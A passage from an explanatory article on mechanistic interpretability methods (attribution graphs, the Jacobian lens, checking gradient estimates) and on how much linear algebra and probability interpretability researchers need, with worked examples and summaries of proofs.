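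Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. The effects of removing one feature on others had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. They also compared how the same changes affected the original and replacement models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. This test froze attention in both models, so it doesn't measure the error that freezing attention introduces.

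Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which they also apply to the graphs of parameter subcomponents from their own adversarial decomposition. They argue that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the computation, because the graph records how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that connects them. For example, xy and x + y − 1 have the same value, 1, and the same gradient, (1, 1), at x = y = 1. A gradient-based graph at that point would be the same for both, but doubling both inputs gives 4 for the first and 3 for the second.

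The objection is weaker for Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model, whose features have a known function, a threshold applied to a weighted sum. But that function describes the replacement model, not the original, and the weights include attention patterns from a single prompt.

### Averaging Jacobians over many prompts

A Jacobian can also be studied as a map from one layer to another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which uses this map to find words that a model is disposed to say. For each layer, the method computes the Jacobian of the final residual stream, at the current and later tokens, with respect to the residual stream at that layer. It then averages these Jacobians over token positions and 1,000 prompts into one matrix, J. For an activation h, it normalises Jh and multiplies the result by the unembedding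 matrix to give every token a score.

The older *logit lens* skips J and applies the unembedding matrix directly to h, as if every layer used the same coordinates. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens produces meaningful words at earlier layers. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The Jacobian lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither word appeared in the output.

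Averaging over prompts is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from the activation's role in one prompt. It can also hide effects that depend on context. For example, if a direction raises a word's score by 1 in half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 in the rest, its average effect is 0. J is also a derivative, so it describes the effects of small changes in the activation h. Multiplying all of h by J applies it to a much larger change, so the readings need testing with interventions.

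In one test, researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the lens directions for two possible answers, such as "soccer" and "rugby", the new answer entered the model's top five predictions in 88 per cent of trials. They also split vectors for whole concepts into a sparse combination of lens directions and a remainder. The sparse combination accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of each vector's variance, yet swapping it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder at the same strength.

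This shows that the average Jacobian identifies directions that have large effects even when the changes are much larger than infinitesimal. Their effect on the model's output is less surprising, since the method selects them for their effect on output words.

### Testing a range of step sizes

Researchers can check whether a gradient is accurate enough by applying a fraction t of the patch, measuring the effect, and comparing it with the prediction, t⟨∇M, δ⟩. Each value of t takes one forward pass. The results for three of the earlier examples follow.

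| Fraction of the patch | ReLU(x − 1): predicted, measured | Normalisation: predicted, measured | Attention weight: predicted, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0, 0 | −0.10, −0.11 | −0.0002, −0.007 |
| 1/2 | 0, 0 | −0.19, −0.25 | −0.0005, −0.50 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | −0.38, −0.60 | −0.0009, −1.00 |

In the normalisation example, the error roughly quadruples each time the step doubles, as Taylor's theorem predicts when the quadratic term dominates. In the ReLU example, the approximation is exact at half the patch but fails completely at the full patch. Agreement at small steps shows only that the gradient is correct near the starting point, so the test must include the full change the researcher wants to explain.

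The sample of components to check should include some with small estimates, because checking only those with the largest can't reveal an important component that the gradient missed. The errors in large estimates are also unrepresentative. When Zhang and colleagues used the median error of the largest estimates to correct the rest, the average error rose in eight of nine settings. If predictions and measurements agree across such a sample at the full step, the gradient can replace patching on similar prompts. If only the rankings agree, the gradient is still useful for choosing which components to patch exactly.

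## How much linear algebra do interpretability researchers need?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much mathematics a newcomer should learn first. Their work includes both checking gradient estimates, which takes a few runs of the model and some calculus, and proving how many dimensions linear probes need, which takes a bound on matrix rank and a theorem about graphs. The evidence consists of testimony, course requirements and examples of mistakes, none of which measures whether people who know more mathematics do better research.

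### What practitioners say they use

In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith name four core ideas from linear algebra: a basis, a change of basis, the fact that a vector space need not have a natural basis, and a matrix as a linear map. They list the SVD, orthogonal matrices and eigenvectors as extras. They also ask for basic probability, gradients and the chain rule, and a thorough knowledge of the transformer. They think people greatly overestimate the skills they need.

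The four core ideas are enough to understand a lot of interpretability theory. For example, someone who knows that a space may have no natural basis can see why a single entry of a query vector has no fixed meaning. But it is hard to see why the cosine between two unembedding vectors depends on the choice of coordinates without one of the extras, the difference between an orthogonal change of basis and any other.

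By 2025 newcomers were hearing advice to move faster by treating the field as an empirical science, spending at most a month on the basics, and learning the rest through small projects. Linear algebra still ranked far above other mathematics in that advice, and newcomers were expected to understand the SVD and low-rank matrices.

Some researchers think less is needed. One who works on machine learning for AI safety reported almost never using 90 per cent of the linear algebra they had learned. They did use a very good intuition for inner products, the knowledge that a matrix product computes many inner products at once, and associativity, the rule that (AB)x = A(Bx).

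Because matrix multiplication is associative, researchers can apply an attention head's matrices W_V and W_O one after the other or combine them into a single matrix, W_OV. In GPT-2 small, applying the 768-by-768 W_OV to a vector takes 589,824 multiplications, while applying W_V and then W_O gives the same answer with 98,304. Researchers use the combined matrix when they study what a head copies.

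This researcher relied more on statistics and probability, and thought that intuition for high-dimensional probability was the only underrated part of mathematics in machine learning. One person disagreed, replying that people who rarely use eigenvectors, even at a whiteboard, may be held back by a poor grasp of them. Another had managed well with little mathematics, but admitted that knowing more might have shown them what they were missing. All such testimony has this weakness, because people can't easily report mistakes they never noticed.

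### What courses and employers ask for

Courses differ widely in how much linear algebra they require. ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp that trains engineers for AI safety research, sends participants preparatory exercises on PyTorch (a programming library for neural networks), a tool for rearranging arrays, and "some linear algebra". Participants then build transformers and replicate published results.

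Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, says its month-long course has more mathematics and less coding than ARENA. It selects mainly for mathematical expertise, which it expects most applicants to have from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The actual requirement may be lower. One person who had taken university courses in calculus and probability, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, learned that this would probably have been enough for the April 2026 group.

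Mechanistic interpretability takes up only one of that course's twenty days. According to Iliad, students cover linear probes, superposition and the link between sparse autoencoders and compressed sensing that day. The prerequisites for the whole course include linear algebra, probability, statistics and information theory.

The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a University of Toronto graduate course running in autumn 2026, spends one week on the linear representation hypothesis, computation in superposition and feature manifolds. It draws on probability, learning theory, geometry, optimisation, game theory and logic. The course has no formal prerequisites, but a graduate mathematics course can probably assume linear algebra without listing it.

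Employers' requirements also vary. For a research post in interpretability, Anthropic looks for a strong record of scientific research in any field and some work on interpretability. The job includes designing experiments on both toy and large models. More theoretical research posts can require a strong mathematical background, and one also calls for expertise in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from complicated probability distributions.

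These requirements mostly reflect the work each course or employer expects people to do. A programme that teaches proofs has good reason to select people who can follow them, but its entry requirements are weak evidence of what someone running activation patching needs.

### What the proofs use

For theoretical work, the published proofs are better evidence than anyone's recollection. The table lists six results and the mathematics behind them.

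| Result | Mathematics in the proof | What would be hard to see without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions exist | Hoeffding's inequality, union bound | how strongly the number depends on the permitted overlap |
| Ivanov and colleagues: the features' dimensionalities add up to at most d | Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, traces | why the fractions in toy models point to tight frames |
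| Garg and colleagues: fixed linear probes need a number of dimensions that grows almost as k² | rank bound for near-identity matrices, Turán's theorem, pigeonhole principle | that a layer can store features linearly without making them all linearly readable |
| Peng and colleagues: under their assumptions, the efficient exact dictionary is unique | restricted isometry, Hall's theorem | that a smaller exact dictionary must sometimes use twice as many features |
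| Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues: a tensor similarity of 1 means the same function up to scale | polarisation, Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Gaussian moments | that very different weights can compute the same function |
| Adler and Shavit: computing m′ features takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits | counting arguments | that a layer can store far more features than it can compute |

Only one of these proofs, the one about dimensionalities, needs nothing beyond a standard linear algebra course. Much of the mathematics in the others is probability and combinatorics. For instance, the proof of the result on linear probes uses graph theory to get from scattered pairs of interfering features to one overloaded probe.

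The uniqueness proof relies even less on vectors. Peng and colleagues link each true feature direction to every learned direction that helps reconstruct it. By Hall's theorem, each true direction can be paired with a different learned direction if and only if every group of true directions is linked to at least as many learned directions in total.

Any small group of n true features is linearly independent, so expressing all of them as combinations of learned features takes at least n learned features. If the learned dictionary always uses fewer than 2k features at once, where k is the most the true dictionary uses at once, a combinatorial argument extends this result to groups of every size. The learned dictionary must then be at least as large as the true one.

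Tensor similarity instead uses *Isserlis' theorem*, which gives the average product of several normal variables with mean zero as a sum over all the ways of pairing them. For independent standard normal variables, only one of the three pairings in x₁x₁x₂x₂ contributes, so the average of x₁²x₂² is 1. All three contribute to x₁⁴, so its average is 3. The Gaussian similarity between the functions x₁² and x₂² is the ratio of these averages, 1/3.

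### Three levels of depth

The mathematics falls roughly into what people need to use existing tools, to design or judge methods, and to prove limits.

**Using tools** requires inner products, matrices as linear maps, changes of basis and gradients. A good test of this knowledge is removing one direction from an activation, which researchers do to see whether a model depends on that direction. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the direction is (3, 4). Their inner product is 13, and the direction's squared length is 25. Subtracting (13/25) × (3, 4) = (1.56, 2.08) from the activation leaves (1.44, −1.08). Someone who forgets to divide by 25 gets (−36, −51), and any change in the model's behaviour will then come mostly from the size of the error.

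**Designing methods** also requires the SVD, eigenvectors, rank, least squares, and enough probability to know how random vectors would behave. One problem at this level is explaining why two standard methods find different directions for the same feature. One method subtracts the average activation without the feature from the average with it. The other fits a linear probe by least squares.

Suppose two independent features have equal variance and the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). For the first feature, the difference of averages gives (1, 0), while the fitted probe is (1, −0.75). Both are correct, since (1, 0) is the feature's direction and (1, −0.75) is the probe that reads it without interference from the second feature. The probe equals 1.56 times the first feature's direction minus 0.94 times the second's, so steering with it would strengthen the first feature and suppress the second.

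Knowledge at this level prevents several other errors:

- **Reading meaning into tied singular vectors.** Software still returns particular vectors when singular values are tied, so a researcher should compare neighbouring singular values before naming a direction.
- **Treating a failed linear probe as proof that a feature is absent.** A single ReLU may still be able to read it.
- **Treating near-orthogonality as a discovery.** Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal too, so small angles between concepts would be more surprising.
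- **Forgetting how many comparisons a search makes.** In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.07 or more in size between two random directions happens about once in 130,000 tries. But if someone searches 131,072 random latents for the best match to a concept, at least one is more likely than not to reach it.

People can learn these as rules of thumb without deriving them. The derivations help when a new method doesn't match the familiar cases.

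**Proving limits** is the deepest level, needed when those calculations no longer work. A simple rank argument shows that linear probes can't read more than d features exactly on every input, but the argument fails if the probes may make small errors. Finding how many dimensions are still necessary in that case takes the rank bound and graph theory in the table.

### Does the deepest level pay?

On one view, theory has followed experiment. Elhage and colleagues found polygons by training small networks in 2022, and the proof relating the polygons' dimensionalities to tight frames came in 2026. Researchers discovered the circle of weekdays and the curve for counting characters by examining trained models. Some theorems have also given bounds too loose to guide practice, such as the published width for computing every pairwise AND.

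Iliad's course materials for mathematicians include a module on proving that an explanation of a network is accurate in the worst case. Its worked example shows that such guarantees become too weak to be useful even for simple models. The module concludes that neither worst-case nor average-case evaluation is enough alone, and points to research on approaches between the two.

The opposing view is that the field has let contradictory claims stand because its terms were unclear. Garg and colleagues argue that the question of how many features a layer can store had no clear answer partly because different versions of the linear representation hypothesis give different answers. Attempting a proof can expose this kind of ambiguity. The natural way to prove their lower bound is to show that some feature directions must overlap, but this works only if each probe points along its own feature, which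 is easy to assume without noticing.

Experimenters can also use theory to decide what to look for. Peng and colleagues, for example, derived temporary feature splitting from their theory and then found cases of it. They acknowledge that the conclusion of their uniqueness theorem is so strong that it could equally be a reason to doubt the hypothesis they started from. In either case, a theorem is useful if it makes a vague hypothesis precise enough for an experiment to contradict.

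Theory has only partly followed experiment. Dictionary learning dates from the 1990s and compressed sensing from the 2000s, well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, but theorems about neural networks in particular came later. Clearer definitions don't always require difficult proofs. In the example of two features in one dimension, a short calculation shows that what a layer stores can differ from what a linear probe can read.

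For most empirical projects, the middle level therefore seems the better one to aim for. It is enough to catch the errors listed above, and a researcher can use a published bound without being able to prove it. Researchers need the deeper mathematics for claims about every possible probe, dictionary or input, because no finite set of experiments can establish such claims.

Such claims matter for safety because a backdoor may respond only to inputs that nobody tests. But Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues obtain their guarantee by changing the architecture. They doubt that ordinary networks allow a similarity measure that is independent of data, unaffected by how the weights are written, and practical to compute.
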